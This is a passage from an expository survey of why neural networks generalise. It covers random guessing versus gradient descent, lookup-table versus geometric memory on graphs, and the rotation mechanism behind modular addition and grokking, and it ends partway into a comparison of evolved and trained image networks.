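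The preference can arise because large networks have parts they don't need. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units, each with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. If two units are enough to compute the target, we can fix their 22 weights and set the outgoing weights of the other 98 to zero. The remaining 980 weights can then take any values without affecting the output. A random draw therefore has at least a one in 3¹²⁰ chance of computing the target exactly. If only one setting of the 1,100 weights did so, the chance would be one in 3¹¹⁰⁰.

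A chance of one in 3¹²⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸, is far too small to find the target by guessing, but it is large enough to guarantee that a random network that fits the training data is very likely to be accurate on new inputs. A network that is wrong on at least 1.5% of new inputs fits 10,000 random training examples with a probability of at most 0.985¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. So on average, at most about four in a billion of the networks that fit are that inaccurate. If the chance were one in 3¹¹⁰⁰, the same reasoning would only show that error rates above about 11% are unlikely.

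According to Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* (2026), Gon Buzaglo and colleagues gave a general argument of this kind in 2024 for weights with a limited set of values. If weights can vary continuously, the settings that reproduce a small network exactly have zero volume. Madhow and Wang therefore let each weight vary within a narrow interval and prove that the output barely changes. They use strongly negative biases to switch off the surplus units, so the weights leading out of those units can take any value in the allowed range.

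Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their error bound is wdWD/n, where W and D are the width and depth of the large network, w and d are those of a small network that explains the data, and n is the number of examples. If W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. The guarantee depends mainly on the size of the smallest network that explains the data and fits inside the large one, and researchers don't need to know that size in advance.

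The proof also covers wrong labels, but the result is weaker. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate levels off at roughly Wε or higher, where W is the network's width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of labels wrong, the bound is at least about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic, and study it to find out what the architecture can contribute without an optimiser.

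### Sixteen images of handwritten digits

Chiang and colleagues found that, with very few training examples, methods without gradients had test accuracies comparable to stochastic gradient descent's. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 networks from gradient descent and 2,000 from random guessing, all of which classified the 16 images perfectly. With every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' study, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%.

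They then changed the starting weights to a scale that is standard in practice. The average for gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guessing did about as well as before. As with the linear classifiers in the previous section, rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the predicted category, so the scale can't affect a guess. It does affect training, because large starting weights produce large scores, which make the loss tiny by the time the network first fits the images. The gradients are then tiny too, and training nearly stops while the category boundary is still close to some of the training images. The apparent tie came from comparing guessing with gradient descent that had effectively stopped early.

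Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guessing. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The solutions that gradient descent tends to reach must therefore be a small part of all the solutions that fit, and the optimiser improves test accuracy beyond what the volume of solutions alone would explain.

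Even so, guessing did much better than a coin toss, which would be right about 50% of the time. It achieved roughly 33 of the 46 percentage points by which gradient descent beat chance. Gradient descent's remaining advantage matters in practice, because it cuts the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. But zeros and sevens are easy to tell apart, and a much simpler learner might also do well on them. The experiment therefore shows that the random networks had a useful bias, but not that this bias was special to deep networks.

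### Width and depth

Another way to separate the effects of the architecture and the optimiser is to vary the size of the network and see whether the results of guessing or gradient descent change. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that guessing improves as networks get wider. They compared networks of different widths at similar loss, after dividing the outputs by a measure of the overall size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output they found on the data, which relates more closely to an image's distance from the decision boundary, the trend reversed.

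The main results use average test accuracy because the choice of correction could reverse the conclusion. Gradient descent became more accurate as networks got wider, on both digits and small photographs, while the accuracy of guessing stayed about the same. The chance that a random network fitted the training images also hardly changed with width, so the benefit of width came from training.

Adding layers, by contrast, made guessing worse, while gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images. Because the decline appeared with both methods, Peleg and Hein attributed it to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with enough data.

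Yotam Alexander and colleagues (2025) proved that, in models like the matrix-completion networks in the previous section, guessing generalises worse as the layers get wider. They believe this is the first proven case in which guessing is inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that guessing generalises better as the number of layers grows, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers. Madhow and Wang cite the work of Alexander's group as evidence of the limits of a purely architectural explanation.

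Some facts about random tables make both results plausible. Each entry in a product of two random layers is a sum over the hidden units. With very many hidden units, the entries become almost independent, so the known entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent from small weights still tends towards low-rank tables, whose entries do depend on one another. Adding layers makes a random product closer to low rank. When every layer is a two-by-two table of numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, each further layer eventually about doubles the typical ratio between the product's two singular values. After ten layers, the larger is usually hundreds or thousands of times the smaller, so the product is close to rank 1.

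### From 30 to 600 training examples

Two groups of experiments seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein found that guessing was inferior to gradient descent on tiny training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) used a method from molecular simulation on larger training sets. In many of its models, the most common solutions generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they examined training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten categories.

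Guess and check isn't feasible at that size, so they estimated how common each kind of solution is without drawing networks independently. Their networks had binary weights (+1 or −1). The smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible networks. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a system's states at each energy. Here it counts the networks with each combination of training and test accuracy.

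The algorithm moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and it keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer, and usually rejects a move to one that seems much more common. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes further visits less likely. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect the true proportions. For example, if one combination contains a thousand times as many networks as another, its estimate has to be a thousand times as high to even out the visits.

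The table shows the results for the smallest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The accuracy for a typical random fit is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. The last column is the error rate of a typical random fit divided by that of gradient descent, calculated from the accuracies.

| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
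|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks as the training set grows. The accuracy gap does usually shrink in percentage points, with some exceptions. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. But both methods approach 100% accuracy, which leaves less room for a gap. Measured by the ratio of error rates, the advantage of gradient descent was larger at 600 examples than at 30 for all three networks tested on MNIST, but smaller for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The shrinking gaps are therefore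 weaker evidence that the two methods converge than they first appear.

The results for gradient descent may also be too low. Gradient descent can't adjust a binary weight in small steps, so the researchers used a method that keeps a continuous version of each weight during training. They report one learning rate for all the networks, and some results varied a lot between runs. If gradient descent performed below its best, the gap between it and random guessing would look too small, as it did in the original comparison on 16 digits.

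Other measurements support the idea that the amount of data changes which solutions are common. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and compared them on only the smallest fraction, which all the networks fitted. The researchers estimated how much space surrounded each solution by moving its weights in 500 random directions until the training loss passed 0.1. Networks trained on more data generalised much better but had less space around them. On a small dataset, the solutions with the most space around them are therefore not the ones that generalise best, which may explain why training on little data doesn't find those that do.

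Extra data shrank almost all the volumes, but those of the poor solutions shrank faster. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with small photographs, though some artificial tasks were exceptions. Their method measures only the region that straight lines from a solution can reach. It doesn't count how many separate solutions of each kind exist, so it could miss that a kind is common because it has many small regions.

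### What small networks leave open

The density estimates cover at most 600 training images and about 152,000 binary weights. The longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks. Nobody knows whether the gap keeps shrinking with millions of examples. The effect of architecture is also unclear at this scale. Wider networks had better typical solutions in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, but the guesses in Peleg and Hein's study didn't improve with width. Greater depth helped in three comparisons and hurt in three.

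Binary weights also rule out some of what happens in ordinary training. They all have the same size, so the network itself can't start with small weights and let the useful ones grow, as the difference-of-squares model did.

Direct sampling is hopeless for a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing random starting weights whose predictions nearly match those of the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards. The estimate is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The method can greatly underestimate this probability, but no plausible correction would make such a search practical.

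The volume hypothesis compares solutions with one another, so the size of that number doesn't refute it. Good solutions could be extremely rare and bad ones rarer still. Consistent with this, Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks had less volume around them than networks that generalised well. They doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples low-loss weight settings exactly in proportion to their volume. They prefer a weaker version, in which the volume of a whole region determines how often training ends there, but the optimiser affects where in the region it ends.

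### What a successful guess explains

When guessing generalises as well as gradient descent, the generalisation doesn't come from the training dynamics, but it still requires an inductive bias. Suppose we replaced the network with a lookup table that holds an independent random label for every possible image. Finding a table that fitted 16 training images would take about 65,000 guesses, and that table would be right about half the time on new images, compared with 82.8% for the random LeNets. Both searches are brute force, so the difference comes from the architecture, which gives similar images related outputs, and from the data, in which similar images tend to have the same label.

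Pasquinelli and Joler could fairly point out that, on a small task, even brute force can produce a network that generalises. But this doesn't show that brute force explains the generalisation, because the same search produces nothing useful with a lookup table. The result also counts against the view that generalisation comes entirely from gradient descent. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, the vast majority of solutions with zero training error should generalise badly. But among Pakman and colleagues' binary networks with 600 training digits, the typical solution was 73% to 77% accurate on a ten-way task, where chance would give 10%.

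Random guessing can't explain how associations develop, because a guessed network gets all its weights at once and so has no order of learning. It couldn't first associate canaries with swimming and later drop the association, as the deep linear network did. These experiments also compared networks mainly by test accuracy, which doesn't show whether guessed and trained networks represent the same images in the same way.

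## Whether associations are stored as a lookup table or as a geometry

In the guessing experiments, random networks beat chance partly because similar images tend to have the same label. Some of what networks learn has no such regularity. Nothing about the word "France" suggests "Paris", so a network has to memorise that pair. The brute-force description should therefore work best for arbitrary pairs like this one. The obvious way to store them is a lookup table, and much of the theory of how language models store facts assumes something close to one.

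### Storing pairs in a matrix

In an associative memory, every item has a code, which is a list of d numbers, and a single table of weights, W, stores every pair of cue and answer. If the cue x (France) has the code e_x and its answer y (Paris) has the code u_y, the pair contributes the table u_y e_xᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in u_y times the j-th number in e_x. W is the sum of these tables over all the pairs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the construction to Teuvo Kohonen in 1972, and Alberto Bietti and colleagues applied it to the weights of transformers in 2023.

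To recall an answer, the network multiplies W by the cue's code. If every code has length 1, the result is

We_x = u_y + Σ (e_j · e_x) u_f(j),

where the sum runs over all the other cues j, and f(j) is the answer to j. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) calls the first term the signal and the second the noise. The noise disappears if all the cues' codes are at right angles to one another, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such codes. Random codes are nearly at right angles, and there can be far more of them.

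With 10,000 pairs and random codes of 1,000 numbers each, the dot product of two different codes is typically about 0.03 in size. The noise adds up to a vector about three times as long as the right answer's code, so the network can't recover that code exactly, but it only has to pick the answer whose code has the largest dot product with We_x. Because the noise points in no particular direction, the right answer scores about 1, give or take 0.1, and the best wrong answer usually scores about 0.4. With 100,000 pairs, the best wrong answer would score about 1.4, and recall would often fail.

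In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved the general result that, with random codes, W can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to d², its number of weights, as long as no two cues share an answer. With codes at right angles, the limit is d pairs. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer of m units can store roughly md pairs. When they trained both kinds of memory, the largest number of pairs each could recall with at least 99% accuracy followed these formulas.

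Training can find such a table in a single step. If the loss is minus the sum of the right answers' scores, its gradient with respect to W is minus the sum of the tables u_y e_xᵀ, so one step of gradient descent from zero produces W, up to a constant factor. This kind of training stores each pair separately and infers nothing from the pairs taken together, which is close to what critics mean by brute-force approximation.

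Learning is less direct when a model must combine a subject with a relation, as in "the capital of France". Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified transformer goes through a stage in which it uses only the relation. In this example, it would spread its guesses over all the capitals before it learned which one belongs to France. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how the choice of optimiser changes this sequence.

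### A chain of three items

Suppose the training data contain the pairs A–B and B–C, in both directions, but never A–C. We can write this as a table with a row and a column for each item, putting 1 where a pair occurs and 0 where it doesn't. This table is the adjacency matrix of a graph, in which the items are nodes and each pair that occurs is an edge joining two of them. An associative memory whose item codes are at right angles to each other reproduces the table exactly, so it scores A–B at 1 and A–C at 0.

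The matrix is also the sum of two components. Each is a pattern over the three items, multiplied by itself and by a strength:

| Pair | First component (strength √2) | Second component (strength −√2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| B–B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

The pattern of the first component is (1, √2, 1)/2, which has the same sign for every item. The pattern of the second is (1, −√2, 1)/2, which changes sign at each step along the chain. A model that keeps only the first component scores A–B at 0.50 and A–C at 0.35. It links A to C because both occurred with B, even though A and C never occurred together.

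A model can store the first component without a table W by giving A, B and C the codes 0.59, 0.84 and 0.59 and scoring each pair by multiplying its two codes. A geometric memory like this stores the associations in the arrangement of the codes, whereas in a lookup the codes are arbitrary.

Adding a second, separate chain D–E–F shows that the model does more than blur the associations, as it might seem to do when each item has one number and every pair gets a positive score. The matrix now has two components of strength √2, one for each chain. A model that keeps both gives each item two numbers, and it scores A–C at 0.35 but A–D at 0. It separates items that are linked through others from items that aren't linked at all, while the lookup scores both pairs at 0.

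One defect of the example is that B's strongest association is with itself. A real network has to correct for this, and the second component could do so. But a model that scores pairs only by the dot product of their codes can't represent a component of negative strength, however long the codes are. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) makes this point about word embeddings that use one code per word.

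### Finding the first step of a path

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) looked for geometric memory in networks that could also have used a lookup table. They trained models on path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The largest graphs in their main result had about 50,000 nodes and 10,000 paths.

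The training data contained two kinds of example. In the first, which covered every edge in both directions, the model received a node and had to predict one of its neighbours. In the second, it received the last node of a path and had to produce the path from the centre outwards. The second kind covered 75% of the paths, and the researchers tested the model on the other 25%, whose edges it had seen only one at a time.

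The first step is hard because the model must choose which of 10,000 branches leads to the given end. After that, it can continue by naming the next node along. With a lookup table, it would have to find the end's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on back to the centre before producing any output. Learning to chain lookups this way should be very difficult, because the loss reflects only the final answer. If each of ten stages had two possible operations, a model would face 1,024 combinations, and getting nine stages right would lower the loss no more than getting none right.

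To rule out help from the later steps, the researchers also trained models on only the edges and the first step. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different architecture for sequences, predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. Guessing among 10,000 branches would be right 0.01% of the time. Accuracy varied by graph but was always far above chance. By contrast, when the graph is in the model's input instead of its weights, transformers trained to predict the next token predict the first step no better than chance, even when there are only a few short paths.

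The models' embeddings suggest how they did it. The embedding of a path's last node was closer to the embedding of its own first node than to those of other paths' first nodes. If all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose embedding best matches that of the given end node, which takes a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

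The researchers also froze the transformer's embeddings at their random starting values, which should prevent it from arranging them geometrically. After 50,000 passes through the data, it hadn't learned the task. They call this preliminary evidence that a lookup can't support chained operations. Nobody has proved that this task is hard for a lookup, since most theorems about such operations concern the worst case in a class of tasks.

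### Explanations the researchers rejected

A lookup and a geometry can both fit the edges, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four reasons why training might prefer the geometry.

The model seems to arrange its codes even without path examples. When the researchers trained only on edges, the ends of each path still had similar embeddings, especially in Mamba. Further training on the first step then produced high accuracy on unseen paths. The researchers report the peak accuracy, which usually collapsed soon afterwards. Reporting the peak inflates the result, but it can't plausibly account for high accuracy when chance is so low.

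The capacity results of Nichani and colleagues suggest that the network has room for a lookup table. The transformers had codes of about 400 numbers, so a single table could hold around 160,000 pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. More direct evidence comes from graphs with about 15 nodes, such as a cycle and a four-by-four grid. The same architecture fitted all the edges by lookup when its embeddings were frozen, but formed a geometry when they were trainable, even without penalties on the weights.

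On the small graphs, gradient descent formed a lookup table within two steps but took between about 100 and 200 to form the geometry, so ease of finding probably doesn't explain why networks learn the geometry.

These step counts aren't strictly comparable. The lookup took two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a geometry to form, and the geometry took about 200 steps at 0.01. Even if the lookup needed ten times as many steps at the lower rate, it would still form about ten times as fast. The researchers also measured the lookup in a network with frozen embeddings, so the two figures don't show how quickly each would form when both can develop in the same network.

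A geometry is not clearly a shorter description of the data than a lookup table, so gradual compression during training may not explain why the geometry forms. For a cycle of 15 nodes, a lookup table that names one neighbour for each node takes 15 × log₂ 15 ≈ 59 bits. A geometry that places the nodes in two dimensions, with 7.5 distinguishable positions along each, takes 2 × 15 × log₂ 7.5 ≈ 87 bits. Storing both directions of every edge separately doubles the lookup table to 117 bits, which is longer than the geometry, but a geometry also formed on small graphs when the data contained only one direction. The overall size of the weights doesn't clearly distinguish the two either.

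The last argument depends on the graph being sparse. A cycle or a path-star has about as many edges as nodes. If every node had hundreds of neighbours, the lookup table would grow with the number of edges, and the geometry might well be much shorter. Noroozizadeh and colleagues restrict the claim to sparse graphs and accept that a different measure of complexity might favour the geometry.

They also doubt that the low-rank bias in matrix completion is a sufficient explanation. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, the network had to fill in missing entries. Here no entries are missing, because the training data specify which pairs are neighbours and which aren't. But the data don't determine the exact scores, since a model predicts A's neighbour correctly whether it scores A–C at 0 or 0.35, as long as it scores A–B higher. A preference among sets of scores that predict equally well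 could therefore still play a role, and the researchers leave that possibility open.

The training procedure can still affect whether a network learns a lookup table or a geometry, even if ease of finding isn't the explanation. On the 15-node cycle, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a network whose starting embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.02 formed a geometry, while one with a standard deviation of 1 ended with a pure lookup. At the larger scale, a much higher learning rate or a strong penalty on the weights also produced a geometry. Starting scale also determined the solution in the difference-of-squares model, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible here.

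### Where the geometry comes from in a simpler model

Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the layers between input and output to study the geometry without competition from a lookup table. The result is a version of Node2Vec, a method that gives each node of a graph a code reflecting its links. The model scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their codes, then turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

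The researchers gave each node 100 numbers, more than the small graphs had nodes, and used no penalty on the weights, so nothing forced the model to learn a compact representation. On the 15-node cycle, dot products could have represented seven components of the adjacency matrix, but the trained model kept only the two that place the nodes around a circle. This is a spectral bias towards the patterns that vary most slowly, in this case over a graph rather than a curve.

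If the rows of V are the nodes' codes, each training step changes them by

ΔV = ηCV, with C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

T contains the true probabilities, which are 1/2 for each of a node's two neighbours in the cycle. P contains the model's predictions, and η is the step size. At the start, the codes are nearly at right angles. If they are also long enough, each node's code matches only itself, so the model predicts that every node is its own neighbour. Training corrects this mistake by shrinking the codes along some patterns faster than along others. In the 15-node cycle, the pattern that alternates most from one node to the next initially shrinks about 23 times as fast as the two smoothest non-constant patterns.

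As the rough patterns disappear, neighbouring codes become more alike and the predictions improve. The smooth patterns then stop shrinking, because C no longer acts on them. C never reaches zero, since the model can't give any node a probability of exactly zero. But the remaining error lies along patterns that the codes no longer contain, so training stops with only the smooth patterns left.

This account is incomplete. It assumes that the patterns stay the same throughout training, which the researchers observed but couldn't prove. Very long training may also make all the codes alike, so the result may depend on stopping before then. The choice of loss also matters. If its hidden layer were wide enough, a network of the kind Saxe and colleagues studied, fully trained with squared error, would reproduce the adjacency matrix exactly and so score A–C at 0.

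The simpler model can't explain why a transformer learns a geometry rather than a lookup table, because the simpler model itself can't practically store a lookup table for most graphs. Its codes were much better organised than the transformer's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias but mix the geometry with some lookup. They don't know how much of each a given transformer contains, or how to separate the two in a network with many layers.

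### Approximating the pairs and arranging the items

These results count against the idea that a network trained on arbitrary pairs simply stores the pairs. The lookup table approximates the adjacency matrix better than the geometry does. In the three-item chain, the lookup table's squared error is 0, while the first component alone has a total squared error of 2. Someone who knew only that training brings a function close to its targets would therefore expect a lookup table, and would not expect the model to find the first step of an unseen path.

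The geometry is still statistical, since anyone with the table of pairs could compute its strongest components directly, as with the word embeddings. Pasquinelli and Joler could also say, correctly, that everything the model encodes about A and C was implicit in its training pairs. But a lookup table trained on the same pairs doesn't make this information available.

Learning theorists usually explain why a network learns one solution rather than another with reasons such as limited capacity, quick discovery and short descriptions. None of these predicts the geometry that the experiment found on sparse graphs. Wilson's soft preference for simple functions could still explain it if someone found a measure by which the geometry is simpler than a lookup table. Until then, calling the result a simplicity bias doesn't explain it.

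Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a lookup table accounts well for separate facts, such as a list of countries and capitals in which no item appears twice. Predictions from the lookup and geometric accounts differ only when facts share items, as A–B and B–C share B.

### Random facts in learned embeddings

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked whether learned embeddings also matter when the facts are random. One of the colleagues, Bietti, helped develop the associative-memory account. They used 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation paired every subject with a different answer, chosen at random from a shared list of 4,096. A small transformer memorised all the facts with learned embeddings of 128 numbers, but with frozen random embeddings it needed 512 numbers for the 16 relations.

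The gap widens as the number of subjects grows. When the researchers kept the rest of the network the same size, each doubling of the number of subjects required about twice as many dimensions with frozen embeddings, but only a constant number of extra dimensions with learned ones.

In the trained models, a subject's embedding was roughly the sum of separate parts, one for each answer, and the later layer selected the part that matched the relation. To test this, the researchers invented new random facts, computed embeddings that contained the new answers in the same format, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Without further training, the network recalled a substantial share of the new facts, so the later layer had learned a general way of selecting answers, not just a table of the original ones.

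In models that were too small, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if someone asked for a person's birthplace and got their occupation. The share was only 39% in one model with frozen embeddings, compared with 84% in its counterpart with learned embeddings, which had similar accuracy.

This result is weaker evidence against the lookup view than the path-star result. The facts are random, so the network can't infer any of them from the others. The embedding table has 128 numbers for each of 4,096 items, or 524,288 numbers for 65,536 facts, which is eight per fact. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their construction has about as many parameters in total as earlier ones. Much of the storage has moved from the later layers to the embeddings, where each subject has its own row, as in a lookup table.

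They also proved that a model needs either a large lookup or very long embeddings to follow a chain of random relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", without writing down the intermediate steps. In their construction, the embedding length grows with Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations and k the number of steps. With 16 relations and three steps, each embedding would need room for 4,096 answers. If the model can write down each intermediate answer, it needs little more room than it would for a single step. A path-star graph has only one route from each end to the centre, which may partly explain why the models could handle so many steps at once.

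### From synthetic graphs to language

Success on path-star graphs also depended on the direction of the edges in the training data. On large graphs, the transformer failed when all the edges it was trained on pointed away from the centre, or all pointed towards it. Language models have a related weakness, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't complete "B is" with A. On small graphs, a geometry formed even when the edges were given in one direction. The researchers don't know whether the transformer needs both directions on large graphs to form the geometry or to use it.

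Other graphs were harder. When every node along the path had two branches, the transformer still beat chance on unseen paths, but it did much worse when the test paths came from parts of the graph in which it had seen no complete paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Siwei Wang and colleagues, in which models trained on graphs of fewer than 500 nodes could reproduce only paths or parts of paths they had already seen. Noroozizadeh's group suspects this was because those models trained on paths alone, without separate examples of the edges.

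The evidence from natural language is mixed. Pretrained models often fail two-step questions, such as one about the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace, when they have to answer immediately. Models trained on synthetic text have learned to combine facts this way, but only with a lot of data, very long training or carefully ordered examples. Names in real text often consist of several tokens, and the same relation can be worded in many ways, so a result about single-token nodes may not carry over. The path-star models were also small or medium-sized and trained from scratch.

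Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in five pretrained language models. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal representation of a subject to the code of the answer, then tested it on other subjects. On facts from a standard Wikipedia collection that the models answered correctly, the map ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The map usually worked best well past the middle layers and less well on the input embeddings, so large models seem to build this structure over several layers. A linear map can show that the information is present, but these tests don't establish that the models use it to answer.

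## Networks with the same outputs and different internal structure

The lookup table and the geometric memory fit the same pairs but store them differently. If the approximated function fully explained what a network learns, two networks with matching outputs would have learned the same thing despite such differences. Researchers have examined this idea with networks that add numbers, draw pictures and predict orbits.

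### Addition on a circle

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small tasks generated by rules of this kind. In some cases the networks fitted the training examples early, did no better than chance on the test examples, and then reached perfect test accuracy after much more training. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to generalise.

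The training answers were right before and after the change, so we can't use them to find out what changed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inside of a trained network and found that it did modular addition by rotation. With a modulus of 5, we can place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, we add their angles, 216° and 288°. The total is 504°, a full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 2.

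He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a network with one hidden layer can add angles. They trained 512 hidden units with a modulus of 23. Each unit's weights settled into a cosine wave, so its weight for the number x was proportional to cos(ωx + φ). Here ω = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus, k is the wave's frequency and φ its starting point, or phase. If the unit squares its input, the numbers x and y produce

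[cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ)]² = 2 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)].

Squaring has turned two separate angles into the angle of the sum. The output weight for a possible answer j is proportional to cos(ωj + 2φ). When many units have evenly spread phases, the terms that contain φ cancel. Up to a constant factor, this leaves

score of j = Σ cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × cos(ω(x + y − j)),

where the sum runs over the frequencies. The last cosine is 1 if j is the right answer. For 3 + 4 with a modulus of 5, there are two frequencies, and the squared factor is 0.65 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

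| Possible answer | Last cosine, k = 1 | Last cosine, k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When the network adds 3 and 4 modulo 5, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3, which are the doubles of the two inputs (3 + 3 and 4 + 4). He et al. proved that these false peaks remain even when the phases and frequencies are perfectly balanced, but that the correct answer always scores higher.

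The network was trained with ReLU units, which don't square their inputs. Replacing ReLU with squaring or the absolute value after training still gave the correct answer for every sum. Replacing it with the identity function or a cube reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, and the identity part cancels across the phases.

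### Why the procedure forms

A table of all 529 sums would give the same answers as the rotation procedure, so the function alone doesn't explain why the network forms cosine waves. According to He and colleagues, a unit's random starting weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. Each frequency grows faster as it gets larger and as its phases in the two layers become better aligned, so the one that starts with the best combination of size and alignment eventually dominates the unit. The proof assumes small starting weights and units that square their input. The random starting weights determine which frequency each unit gets, but cosine waves appeared in every run.

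*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the same waves from a different approximation of training, in which inactive units compete to become useful and active ones then lower the loss. It also lists rival explanations, including a bias towards wide margins and a bias towards simplicity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that training need not find waves just because a network can use them to add. It criticises an earlier analysis for assuming that waves are relevant by splitting the weights into waves from the outset. The 2026 paper instead starts from the distribution of the training data, derives the largest terms of the gradient, and uses them to work out which waves will grow. This comes closer to the standard in the first section because it doesn't presuppose that waves matter.

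The delay depends on holding back some of the sums from training and on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the sums. It first learned the training sums and their reversals (4 + 3 if it had seen 3 + 4), but failed on every other test sum. At that stage, each unit contained its dominant wave and remnants of the others. Weight decay removed the remnants, and the test loss dropped sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became the main influence and slowly raised accuracy towards 100%.

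*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which one part of the network memorises, another generalises, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorising takes larger weights as the training set grows, so the researchers predicted that a network that had already generalised would stop generalising if they trained it further on a much smaller set. Their experiments confirmed this "ungrokking".

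The evidence for gradual change during the delay comes from measures that researchers design after analysing the finished network, so they couldn't have used those measures to predict an unknown procedure. The delay may also be unusual. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the delay was weaker and required a slightly non-standard setup. The waves don't depend on the delay, however, since He and colleagues also found them when they trained networks on the complete table.

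### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so its complete output is a single image. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can view it as an image too.

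The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 images, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and connections of the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. The site set no target, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, and the resulting image looked identical.

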